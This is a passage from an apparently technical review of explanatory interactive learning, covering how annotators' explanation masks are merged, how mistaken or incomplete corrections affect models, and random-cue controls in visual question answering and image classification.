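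### Merging several people's marks

Most training methods need one mask per item, so a project with several annotators has to merge their marks. A union keeps everything anyone marked, an intersection keeps only what everyone marked, and a majority vote keeps what more than half marked.

Whether a union or an intersection is more cautious depends on what the marks mean. In the pixel example, if the marks show what the model should ignore, the system penalises 190 pixels with a union and 60 with an intersection, so the intersection is more lenient. If the marks instead show the right reason, and the system penalises everything outside them, it penalises 810 pixels with a union and 940 with an intersection, which makes the intersection stricter.

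Muscato and colleagues reproduce a HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration, in which three people highlighted words. Keeping every word that anyone marked gives nine words, a majority vote keeps six, and requiring all three people to agree keeps four. The majority vote drops "idiot", the plainest insult in the post, because only one person marked it. It also drops the label that the word supported, because the same person was the only one to call the post offensive and not hateful.

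For corrections that flag a wrong reason, the effect of merging follows from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Take three annotators who each flag 70% of wrong reasons and 20% of sound ones, and whose mistakes are independent. If 5% of the model's reasons are wrong, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of corrections justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 70% | 20% | 16% |
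| Any of the three flags it | 97% | 49% | 9% |
| At least two flag it | 78% | 10% | 28% |
| All three flag it | 34% | 1% | 69% |

The majority vote improves both rates, while the other two rules improve one and worsen the other. But this depends on annotators making mistakes independently, and people often share misconceptions. Suppose 75% of people would wrongly reject the word "problems" as evidence of a positive review. A majority of three annotators would then reject it 84% of the time, so voting would make the error more likely.

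Majority voting also works badly when any one of several reasons is enough to justify a label. If three people each mark a different insult in the same comment, no word has a majority and the merged mask is empty. A method that penalises the model for relying on words outside the mask would then train it to ignore all three insults. Taking the union of the masks keeps all three, but it also keeps every word marked by mistake.

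Averaging scores each word or pixel by the share of people who marked it, which avoids a hard cut-off. Jalaboi and colleagues did this for the outlines in DermX, using only the marks of dermatologists who had made the correct diagnosis. For the list of relevant features, they used a union, counting a feature if at least one of those dermatologists had named it.

Mathew and colleagues averaged the annotators' highlights in HateXplain and used a softmax function to turn the averages into target attention weights that sum to 1. If all three annotators mark the same 5 words in a 23-word post, a plain softmax still gives 57% of the weight to the 18 unmarked words. Mathew and colleagues therefore added a setting that concentrates the weight on the marked words. Averaging also doesn't distinguish a careless click from a considered minority view, because a word marked by one annotator in three gets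 a value of one third in either case.

The choice of rule may affect accuracy only modestly. Muscato and colleagues trained a model's attention to match either the majority's words or the union. On HateXplain, accuracy was 69.6% with the majority and 67.4% with the union. On HateBRXplain, it was 90.4% and 89.7%. They used a single random seed, so chance could explain these differences.

A majority vote works when annotators disagree through carelessness, and a union of their marks works when an item has several sufficient reasons. No merging rule can settle a real difference of view, because someone has to decide whose reasons the model should follow. Keeping each person's marks at least leaves that decision open. Jakobsen and colleagues published each annotator's marks with their age group and ethnicity, and HateXplain and HateBRXplain also allow comparisons between individuals. Few datasets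 on subjective tasks include several people's labels and highlighted words for the same text, which is partly why Muscato and colleagues limited their 2026 study to two datasets.

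## What mistaken and incomplete corrections do to a model

Whatever merging rule a project uses, the model will receive some wrong corrections and miss others that it needs. A model with two features is enough to show how differently these two problems affect what is learned.

### A model that can be solved by hand

Suppose a model has to predict a label *y*, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, from two inputs. The sound feature is $x_1 = y + e_1$, and in the training data the shortcut is $x_2 = y + e_2$. The noise terms $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent and normal, with variances 1 and 0.25, so the shortcut follows the label more closely in training than the sound feature does. At test, $x_2 = s + e_2$, where *s* is 1 or −1 with equal probability and is independent of *y*.

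The model computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and predicts the sign of the result. The derivative of this output with respect to an input is simply the input's weight. A gradient penalty like that of Ross and colleagues therefore becomes a penalty on the squared weight, and it grows with the number of examples on which an annotator marks the feature as irrelevant. Training with squared loss minimises

$$
E\left[(y - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2)^2\right] + p_1w_1^2 + p_2w_2^2,
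$$

where *E* is the average over the training data, $p_2$ comes from correct corrections ("ignore the shortcut") and $p_1$ from mistaken ones ("ignore the sound feature"). The averages needed are $E[x_1^2] = 2$, $E[x_2^2] = 1.25$ and $E[x_1x_2] = E[x_1y] = E[x_2y] = 1$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$
(2 + p_1)\,w_1 + w_2 = 1, \qquad w_1 + (1.25 + p_2)\,w_2 = 1.
$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves $(1 + p_1)\,w_1 = (0.25 + p_2)\,w_2$, so the ratio of the weights is

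$$
r = \frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{1 + p_1}{0.25 + p_2}.
$$

Marking a feature changes the ratio exactly as adding noise of variance *p* to that feature would. Without corrections, the shortcut gets four times the weight of the sound feature.

Only this ratio affects the sign of the output. At test, the coin agrees with the label half the time and misleads the model the other half, which gives

$$
\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/4}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 - r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/4}}\right),
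$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. The table splits a total penalty of 10 between the two features according to the share of corrections that are wrong.

| Corrections that are wrong | Penalty on shortcut | Penalty on sound feature | Weight ratio *r* | Accuracy on held-back training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections made | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 99% | 54% |
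| 0% | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 86% | 84% |
| 25% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 92% | 81% |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 1.14 | 97% | 71% |
| 75% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.09 | 99% | 56% |
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 44.00 | 98% | 50% |

With perfect corrections, the model reaches 84% test accuracy, the most that the sound feature alone allows. The first mistakes lower accuracy only slightly. The annotator from the earlier examples flags 70% of wrong reasons and 20% of sound ones. Every explanation here highlights one feature of each kind, so 22% of her corrections would be wrong, and test accuracy would be about 82%.

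The scores on held-back training data mostly move in the opposite direction. A team that judged its annotators on such data would conclude that the perfect annotator had lowered the model's score by 13 points and that the annotator who was wrong three times out of four had done no harm.

Corrections help in this example as long as fewer than 80% of them are wrong, whatever the total penalty. The limit is this high because the shortcut is much less noisy in training than the sound feature, so a penalty of 1 multiplies the shortcut's effective noise by five but only doubles the sound feature's. The limit would be 50% if the two features were equally noisy in training, and lower if the shortcut were noisier.

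Corrections that are wrong half the time carry no information about which feature to ignore, yet they raise accuracy from 54% to 71%. They penalise both weights equally, so the model relies on the two features more evenly, which helps when it had relied too much on one. An improvement after correction therefore does not prove that the corrections were right. Random corrections have also raised accuracy in visual question answering.

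Missing corrections do much less damage than mistaken ones. Suppose the annotator makes only a quarter of the needed corrections and no mistaken ones, so the penalty is 2.5 on the shortcut and zero on the sound feature. Test accuracy is still 82%. If the other three quarters are mistaken instead of missing, test accuracy is 56%.

Correct feedback can, however, make a model slightly worse if the annotator overlooks a whole shortcut. With a second shortcut added, as clean as the first in training and just as useless at test, the model scores 57% without corrections. If the annotator puts the full penalty of 10 on one shortcut and misses the other, accuracy falls to 54%. Before the correction, the two shortcuts sometimes contradicted each other at test and cancelled out, which left the decision to the sound feature. After it, the remaining shortcut dominates. Ghitu and colleagues name this risk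 as a main limitation of their method.

The example is much simpler than training a network on images. A linear model has one weight per feature, so correcting it on one input changes how it treats every input, while a network can learn to ignore a square in one image and still use it in another. Every mistaken correction in the example penalizes the only sound feature, but in an image most mistaken marks would probably cover some pixels that don't matter. The example also assumes unlimited training data and evenly spread mistakes, and all sensible explanation methods agree on a linear model.

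### Useless masks and half masks

In their 2022 comparison, Friedrich and colleagues tested real networks with correct masks and two kinds of simulated faulty mask. Arbitrary feedback marks a 5×3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, which contains neither the digit nor the square on Decoy-MNIST. Incomplete feedback marks only half of the correct region, which is the square for most methods and the digit or garment for HINT.

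The comparison covers the three methods described earlier and three more penalties. RRR-G penalises Grad-CAM maps instead of input gradients. RBR (Right for Better Reasons) penalises influence functions, which require second derivatives. CDEP uses contextual decomposition to estimate how much a marked region contributes to the output, and penalises that estimate. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network trained without corrections.

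| Method | Decoy-MNIST: arbitrary | Half | Correct | Decoy Fashion-MNIST: arbitrary | Half | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty (RRR-G) | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
| Influence penalty (RBR) | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| CDEP | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
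| Reward (HINT) | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Counterexamples (CAIPI) | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

With incomplete feedback, the gradient penalty kept 98% of the gain it had with correct feedback on the digits. The Grad-CAM penalty kept about half of its gain, and counterexamples kept a third on the digits and 12% on the clothes. Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete and correct feedback as "nearly on par for all methods", which fits the gradient penalty on the digits but not the Grad-CAM penalty or counterexamples. Counterexamples lose most of their gain because the shade of half a square identifies the digit just as well as the shade of a whole one, so a copy with half the square scrambled still contains the shortcut. The gradient penalty probably does better because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it can hardly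 become insensitive to one half of a grey patch while staying sensitive to the other.

More complete masks are evidently not always better. In HINT's results on the clothes, masks of half the garment raised accuracy by 21 points, while masks of the whole garment had no effect on it. The paper does not explain the difference, but chance is unlikely because the spread between runs was under 5 points in both cases.

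Arbitrary masks should change nothing, and for every method except RBR and CDEP, the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. RBR lost an average of 22.1 points on the digits, with a standard deviation of 39.6 over five runs, so the runs must have differed widely. Two networks that collapsed to guessing and three that gained about 9 points would produce roughly these figures. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse. They generally had trouble keeping RBR stable, and had set its penalty strength to 100,000.

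CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that it fails a basic sanity check. They add that it improved even with empty masks, but those gains (3.5 and 6.0 points) were smaller than their standard deviations, so the result for arbitrary masks is much stronger evidence. CDEP's penalty strength was 1,000,000, and perhaps a penalty that strong restrains the network in general, as equal penalties do in the linear example.

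Friedrich and colleagues take these experiments as evidence that the methods are robust to feedback of varying quality. The experiments support this for the gradient penalty, but they have limits. The arbitrary masks never touch the digit, so they simulate an annotator who clicks on an empty patch of background. An annotator who marks the strokes of the 7 is the greater concern. The team also chose each penalty strength by accuracy on test images without the shortcut, and a real project usually doesn't have such images.

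### Masks that cover the right reason

Ghitu and colleagues came closer to testing that kind of mistake. They corrupted masks in four ways and trained networks with their own version of the gradient penalty on Decoy-MNIST and on skin images with similar coloured patches:

- Shrinking the mask, so that it covered only part of the patch, hardly mattered.
- Enlarging it did the most damage, because the larger mask also covered useful parts of the image.
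- Shifting it slightly, so that it still overlapped the patch, lowered accuracy.
- Moving it far from the patch lowered accuracy too, although the team thinks strong gradients in the newly marked region offset part of the harm.

The last two faults did more harm on the skin images, where the masks were large.

The linear model behaves the same way. When an annotator always marks both features, adding a penalty of 10 to each, the model's test accuracy is 72%, compared with 84% when the annotator marks only the shortcut. An annotator who marks too little still penalizes the shortcut, but less strongly.

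When people mark what a model should ignore, they should draw the outline too tight rather than too loose. When they mark the right reason and the system penalises everything outside it, they should draw the outline too loose, because a tight one exposes part of the right reason to the penalty. Some participants in the blurred-face experiments moved a correct box off part of the face. With this second method, their corrections would have trained a classifier to ignore that part.

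Ghitu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should care more about the quality of masks than about their number, but their evidence on number is mixed. When they provided masks for fewer training images, the performance of the ordinary gradient penalty fell quickly. A variant of their own method, which penalises a guaranteed upper bound on the gradient, kept its accuracy until no masks were left. In this experiment they also reduced weight decay, the general penalty on all of a network's weights, as they removed masks. In an earlier attempt they had left weight decay at its best setting, and every method that used it scored about the same however few masks it had. They suspect that in many earlier methods, weight decay did more than the corrections to control the shortcut, or was at least indispensable.

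If corrections helped only by regularizing the model, the field would have little reason to use annotators, since weight decay needs none. But regularization alone doesn't explain the results of Friedrich and colleagues. In their experiments, empty masks changed accuracy by less than 3 points for every method except CDEP, so the gains of 20 or 30 points from correct masks required masks that marked something.

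### Maps that disagree after a correction

An annotator normally checks a correction by looking at the next explanation. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, showed that this check can be misleading. They corrected networks on Decoy-MNIST by penalising one or more types of explanation map, then measured how much of the decoy square each type still highlighted. The score is the percentage of the square's pixels whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all maps.

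| Maps penalised in training | Input gradients | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 41% | 39% | 60% | 78.9% |
| Input gradients | 0% | 0% | 13% | 32% | 98.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 12% | 21% | 2% | 33% | 97.4% |
| Input gradients and Grad-CAM | 0% | 2% | 3% | 30% | 98.1% |
| Both, plus influence functions | 0% | 0% | 4% | 28% | 98.3% |

The network recovers its full accuracy with the penalty on input gradients, but its LIME maps still highlight part of the square. An annotator who reviewed this network with LIME would reasonably mark the square again, and the correction would be a false alarm caused by the map. The disagreement arises partly because the score gives equal weight to all responses above the threshold, whether weak or strong.

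A clean map can also mislead. On the decoy clothing images in the 2022 comparison, the Grad-CAM penalty cut the share of the square highlighted in Grad-CAM maps from 35% to 5%. An annotator looking at those maps would think the model was fixed. Yet its test accuracy was 78.6%, about 10 points below that of a network trained on images without the squares. Its accuracy on its own training images had also dropped to 90%, so the penalty may have removed the shortcut but damaged something else, which the Grad-CAM maps would not reveal.

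Penalising several types of map at once made the maps agree better, but it didn't raise accuracy on the digits, which was already close to the maximum. Combining methods helped more when one of them had failed. On the clothing images, HINT alone scored 58.2%, and HINT with the gradient penalty scored 89.4%. If annotators can say both what to ignore and what to use, it may be worth recording both.

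### "Ignore this" and "focus on this"

In *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared telling a model what to ignore with telling it what to focus on. They trained networks on Fashion-MNIST images with squares in the corners. One version of the data placed the squares at random, and the other used the same corner for every image of a class. A simulated annotator marked either the square to ignore or the garment to focus on, always accurately.

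| | No feedback | "Focus" | "Ignore" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random corners | 87.7% | 85.2% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy, one corner per class | 88.0% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| Overlap of map and garment (Dice), random corners | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Overlap of map and garment (Dice), one corner per class | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |

Hagos and colleagues recommend collecting "ignore" feedback, and the overlap scores support this. The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence, because they trained only one network per condition and the gap with random corners is a third of a point.

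Compared with no feedback, both kinds of correct feedback lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. The uncorrected networks were already almost as accurate as networks that Friedrich and colleagues trained on clothes without squares (89.1%), so the squares were evidently doing little harm. There was almost nothing to gain from removing them, and the additional loss term still constrained the network. An annotator who keeps correcting a model that no longer needs it can therefore make it worse, even if every correction is accurate. Accuracy also fell in some later experiments with real users' edits.

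### Training methods that allow for sloppy masks

Some researchers have tried to make training more robust to faulty corrections. In *RES*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022) start from two faults they expect in hand-drawn masks. People draw boundaries imprecisely, and they stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. For example, someone explaining why a photograph shows wild nature may outline two flowers and leave out a third.

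Let *H* be the person's mask, with the value 1 where the model should look, −1 where it should not, and 0 where the person marked nothing. *M* is the model's saliency map, and $\hat{M}$ is the same map after a threshold has turned every pixel into 1 or −1. In simplified notation, the loss for one image is

$$
L_{\text{RES}} = \max\!\left\{0,\; \big\lVert (\hat{M} - H)\cdot \mathbf{1}[H \neq 0] \big\rVert - \alpha \right\} \;+\; d\!\left(M\cdot \mathbf{1}[H \neq 0],\; h(H)\cdot \mathbf{1}[H \neq 0]\right).
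$$

The factor $\mathbf{1}[H \neq 0]$ is 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest, so the forgotten flower adds no penalty. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the map and mask can disagree before the model is penalized. The function *h* blurs the mask, which softens the target near its edges, and *d* measures the distance between the blurred mask and the map.

The experiments used masks drawn by people, which most work in this area does not. Networks trained on 100 photographs classified people as men or women, or scenes as natural or urban. Ordinary training reached 68.4% and 93.4% accuracy on the two tasks. GRADIA and HAICS, two methods that treat masks as accurate, reached 69–70% and about 95%, while RES with a fixed blur reached 71.3% and 95.9%. RES improved the maps more than the accuracy. On the photographs of people, the maps' overlap (IoU) with the human masks rose from 0.14 to 0.23,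 compared with 0.17 and 0.18 for the other two methods.

With only 10 or 20 training photographs, GRADIA and HAICS did worse than training without masks, while RES still helped. Gao and colleagues attribute this to noise in the masks, which is plausible, since a few bad outlines matter more when there are so few photographs. But they didn't measure the noise or try cleaner masks. The allowance $\alpha$ seems to contribute little, because RES beat ordinary training at every value they tried, including zero.

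Sun and colleagues used this loss in DeepFuse, the tool with which twelve developers corrected a network. The loss therefore gave some protection against careless outlines in the corrections that produced the gain of about 4 points.

None of this protects against errors of judgement, since an annotator can draw a sharp, complete mask that wrongly marks the grey square as the reason for a 7. Recognising such an error requires information from outside the mask, such as other annotators' masks. *MAGI Multi Annotated Explanation Guided Learning* (2023) uses several people's masks for medical images and infers during training who drew each one. It outperformed earlier methods on two datasets. In principle, this attribution lets a system learn an individual annotator's habits instead of averaging them into a combined mask.

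### Mistaken labels for concepts

Outlines matter less when the explanation consists of named properties. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts, such as "grey back" or "orange beak", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. A person can change the predicted class by switching a concept from yes to no. People must label which concepts are present in each training image, and a labelling mistake gives the model a wrong reason for the class.

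Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of incorrect concept labels. They flipped each label at random with a fixed probability and trained models to recognise 200 bird species from 112 concepts.

| Concept labels flipped | Accuracy | Accuracy after correcting every predicted concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
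| 20% | 50.4% | 95.7% |
| 30% | about 23% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

This decline is far steeper than in the linear example, partly because many concepts are rare. Suppose 5% of the birds have a certain kind of tail. If 10% of the labels are flipped, only about a third of the images labelled as having that tail really have it. If 40% are flipped, only 7% do. Park and colleagues found that most of the damage was to about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, the models got these concepts right 40% of the time and the others 99% of the time. For nearly every species, the five concepts that mattered most for recognising it were in this vulnerable group.

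Accuracy fell much less on a set of animal photographs, from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% of the labels flipped and to 41.9% with 40%. So the same rate of annotation errors can reduce accuracy by different amounts on different datasets.

Park and colleagues also flipped the species labels (the answers) instead of the concept labels (the reasons). This did far less harm, and flipping both was hardly worse than flipping the concept labels alone. They attribute this partly to the models' final step, a single linear layer too simple to memorise many wrong answers. An ordinary network might well behave differently.

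The last column of the table shows accuracy after the team replaced every predicted concept with the true one at test time. A model trained on clean labels then made almost no errors, but a model trained with 40% of the labels flipped got only 53% right. It had learned the wrong connections between concepts and species, and correcting the concepts for an individual bird can't repair those. A few wrong corrections also clearly lowered the accuracy of models trained on noisy labels, while hardly affecting the model trained on clean ones.

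Choosing which concepts to correct helps considerably when the noise is moderate. With 20% of the labels flipped, correcting five random concepts per image raised accuracy from 50.3% to 56.2%, while correcting the five with the least certain predictions raised it to 71.2%, close to the clean model's 74.3%. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights where small changes don't increase the loss much, added about 4 points before any correction. With 40% of the labels flipped, combining this method with ten uncertainty-based corrections per image gave an accuracy of only 12.4%. All these corrections used the true concept values, so corrections by real annotators would probably improve accuracy less.

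*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) changes the loss instead. When 10% to 40% of labels were flipped, models trained with the standard loss predicted both concepts and classes significantly worse, again except on the animal photographs. With the alternative loss, concept predictions held up better and later corrections generally kept more of their benefit. Both studies flipped labels mostly at random, whereas people's mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous concepts and on misconceptions that many annotators share. More data averages out random flips much better than it does shared mistakes.

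## Whether the content of a correction matters

In the two-feature example, corrections that were wrong half the time still produced 17 of the 30 points gained from perfect ones. Separating that part of a gain from the rest takes a control, in which the same training runs again with random corrections. The gain then splits into

$$
A_{\text{human}} - A_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{none}})}_{\text{effect of the extra training}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{human}} - A_{\text{random}})}_{\text{effect of the content}},
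$$

where *A* is the test accuracy with human corrections, random ones or none. Reversed corrections, which mark whatever the person left unmarked, are a harsher control. If they work as well as the originals, what the person marked cannot explain the gain.

### Random cues in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) ran both controls on HINT and a related method, Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. SCR penalises a network if a region people consider unimportant affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalises the network if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

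The researchers used VQA-CPv2, the dataset on which HINT had shown its gains, where the common answers differ between training and test. They fine-tuned an already trained network with human cues, reversed cues (1 minus each region's human score), or random scores between 0 and 1.

| Fine-tuning | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test, yes/no questions | Test, other questions (not counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
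| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 41.1% | 47.2% |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9% | 48.2% | 65.2% | 47.5% |
| HINT, reversed cues | 71.2% | 48.0% | 67.2% | 47.1% |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0% | 48.1% | 66.9% | 46.9% |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9% | 49.1% | 70.3% | 48.0% |
| SCR, reversed cues | 75.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 46.4% |
| SCR, random cues | 70.0% | 49.1% | 74.7% | 45.1% |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0% | 48.9% | 69.8% | 47.8% |

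For HINT, the content of the human cues accounts for 0.1 of the 8.1 points gained. Drawing new random scores on every pass through the data made no difference, so the cues did not have to stay the same between passes.

The last row uses no human input. Its loss is

$$
L = \text{BCE}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(\hat{y}, 0),
$$

where BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual loss for scoring each possible answer as right or wrong. The second term treats every answer as wrong, including the correct one. It pushes hardest against answers to which the network gives a high probability, and those include the ones it gives out of habit. Applying this penalty to 1% of the training questions was enough.

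Shrestha and colleagues conclude that HINT and SCR work as regularisation, weakening whatever the network has learned most strongly. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is a more common answer than "yes" in the training data but less common in the test data. Anything that weakens the tendency to answer "no" therefore raises the test score, and nearly all of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions. On VQAv2, where that tendency is as useful at test as in training, every version of the fine-tuning lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to between 59% and 63%.

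They also cite the fall in training accuracy, arguing that a network that really used the picture would do well on both sets. The random cues support their conclusion, but the fall in accuracy is weaker evidence, because removing a shortcut lowers accuracy wherever the shortcut still works. Perfect corrections lowered accuracy in this way in the two-feature example.

Human cues did change the networks somewhat. The rank correlation between HINT's importance scores and the human ones was 0.10 with human cues, 0.05 with random cues and 0.01 without fine-tuning. But for 70% of the correct answers HINT gave with human cues, the region that mattered most to the network was not among the three most relevant ones. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, but random cues did better on yes/no questions, which offset the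 difference in the total score.

On Decoy-MNIST, however, HINT gained far more from correct masks than from arbitrary ones. This is probably because the shortcut there, a grey square, is in the picture, so marks on the picture can steer a network away from it. Such marks can't address the habit of answering "no", which comes from the wording of the question.

The control also affects how to interpret tests with faulty feedback. A method that makes no use of its corrections is unaffected by bad ones, so robustness to annotators' mistakes is useful only if good feedback works better than arbitrary feedback. Reversing every human cue lowered HINT's score on VQA-CPv2 by 0.2 points, but that small drop alone doesn't show useful robustness. CDEP's gain from arbitrary masks counts against it by this standard, while the gradient penalty meets the standard on Decoy-MNIST.

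### Objectives that depend on the marks

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, accepted the criticism of earlier methods and looked for a way of training that would pass the control. Their networks receive each picture as a set of boxes around objects. Annotations divide the boxes into important and unimportant ones, and the method can hide a box by replacing its features with a constant. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary loss:

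- Sufficiency: the network should answer correctly when it sees only the important boxes.
- Uncertainty: when it sees only the unimportant boxes, it should give every possible answer the same probability.
- Invariance: the importance scores of unimportant boxes should be zero, much as in the original gradient penalty.
- Alignment: the importance scores of all the boxes should resemble the annotations.

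Together they give

$$
L = \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda_2\,\text{CE}(f(x_e), y) + \lambda_3\,\text{KL}(U \,\|\, f(x_u)) + \lambda_4 \lVert \tilde{e}_u \rVert_1 - \lambda_5 \cos(e, \tilde{e}).
$$

Here *f* gives the network's answer probabilities, *y* is the correct answer, and CE is the ordinary classification loss. The input $x_e$ is the picture with only the important boxes visible, and $x_u$ is the picture with only the unimportant ones visible. KL measures how far the network's probabilities are from the uniform distribution *U*. The symbol *e* stands for the annotations, $\tilde{e}$ for the network's importance scores (from input gradients), and $\tilde{e}_u$ for the scores of the unimportant boxes.

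The next table gives accuracy on ordinary test questions before the slash and on questions with a different distribution of answers after it. "Random hiding" uses no annotations and trains the network on extra copies of each picture with a fresh random selection of boxes hidden.

| Data | No annotations | Random hiding | VisFIS, real annotations | VisFIS, random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
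| CLEVR-XAI | 71.4% / 36.8% | 71.7% / 39.1% | 72.8% / 43.8% | 69.7% / 33.3% |
| GQA | 51.8% / 31.8% | 51.6% / 31.7% | 54.8% / 34.9% | 49.8% / 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | 37.5% / 28.8% | 38.0% / 29.3% | 38.8% / 31.2% | 37.2% / 27.5% |

Real annotations did better than both random annotations and no annotations on all three datasets, and the gains on ordinary questions are hard to explain as the result of weakening a habit the model had learned. Random annotations did harm here, which widens the gap between them and real ones, so the comparison with no annotations is also needed. HINT and SCR did not significantly beat the better of the two baselines on any of these datasets, in line with Shrestha and colleagues' earlier findings.

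However, the conditions were favourable. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes with exact annotations, and GQA's annotations come from the program behind each question and a description of the scene. Only VQA-HAT uses maps of where people looked, which Das and colleagues collected, and the gain over the better baseline was smallest there (0.8 and 1.9 points). None of the three datasets contains people's corrections of a model's explanations. The benefit also depended on the amount of data, and on GQA it was largest with between 10,000 and 300,000 training questions.

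Ying and colleagues also randomised the annotations for one objective at a time on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy on the shifted questions fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random annotations for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. Accuracy probably falls most for sufficiency because fixed random annotations often hide the object the question is about, so the network can only learn to guess from the wording.

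With random annotations for invariance, accuracy was 44.2%, no worse than before. Invariance is the objective closest to marking what a model should ignore, the most common kind of correction in this field. The other three objectives still had the real annotations, so the invariance term may have been redundant. The study did not test the invariance term on its own with random annotations.

Answers were more accurate where explanations matched the annotations better, but only when the importance scores were faithful to the network. Among faithful explanations, about 90% of answers were correct where the match was best and about 12.5% where it was worst. Among unfaithful explanations, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. This is a correlation, but it fits the earlier evidence that making a map look better may not change anything else.

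### Missing objects and tests that do not need the picture

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that faulty data had hidden much of the benefit of human cues. The networks in these studies take as input a list of objects found by an automatic detector. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, a cue that correctly points to the cow trains the network to rely on features that describe a horse. In their GQA data, the detector's output contained everything needed to answer only 30% of the training questions and about a quarter of the test questions.

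Matching cues to objects by location added more errors because it also counted neighbouring objects as relevant. It selected an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 also matched in content.

Reich and Schultz described each object by its name, attributes and position, which let them add missing objects and correct wrong ones in the training data. The table shows accuracy on questions with shifted answers for which the detector had found everything relevant.

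| Training data | No cues | HINT | SCR | VisFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's objects, cues matched by location | 55.9% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 57.6% |
| Completed objects, cues matched by location | 62.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 66.4% |
| Completed objects, cues matched by content | 62.5% | 64.2% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

With clean data, the gain from VisFIS rose from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and HINT went from a small loss to a small gain. Completing the objects without any cues added 6.6 points, more than the cues did.

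Reich and Schultz did not repeat the random-cue control, so part of these gains could still be regularisation. The last two rows are a partial substitute, since they differ only in the accuracy of the cues. More accurate cues raised VisFIS's score by 2.4 points and those of HINT and SCR by less than a point. With a second network, LXMERT, VisFIS scored 69.9% without cues, 72.7% with cues matched by content and 68.5% with cues matched by location, so imprecise cues were worse than none. The corresponding difference for HINT was 0.1 points.

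The same repairs brought no consistent benefit on VQA-HAT. Reich and Schultz point to its sparse object descriptions and to questions that depend more on common sense. But VQA-HAT is also their only dataset whose cues record where people looked, so the strongest evidence that content matters comes from cues that no annotator drew for the purpose.

Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* that the tests themselves are also a problem. On VQA-CPv2, the network that Shrestha and colleagues had started from answered 36% of questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects, and only 14% correctly while relying on them. A method that improves the network's use of the picture may therefore not raise its score on such a test. So although human cues did not raise the score, they may still have taught the network something.

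Reich and Schultz built a stricter test from GQA by changing an object in the picture's description, for example from a cat to a dog, and leaving the question unchanged. Networks rarely answered these questions correctly without using the relevant object (3% to 6% of cases). Their overall accuracy was 14% to 21%, and training on completed objects raised it to between 59% and 64%. However, the experiment compared networks and training data, not human and random cues.

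### Faces, irises and chest X-rays

The control's result is clearer in image classification. In *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024) trained networks to make their saliency maps resemble human ones. Non-experts marked the regions that helped them recognise computer-generated faces and fake irises, and the researchers kept only marks from people who classified the image correctly. For chest X-rays, they used recordings of radiologists' eye movements. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three network designs.

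| Map used in training | Fake faces | Fake irises | Abnormal chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Random noise | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Reversed human map | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Fixed spot in the centre | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Human map | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

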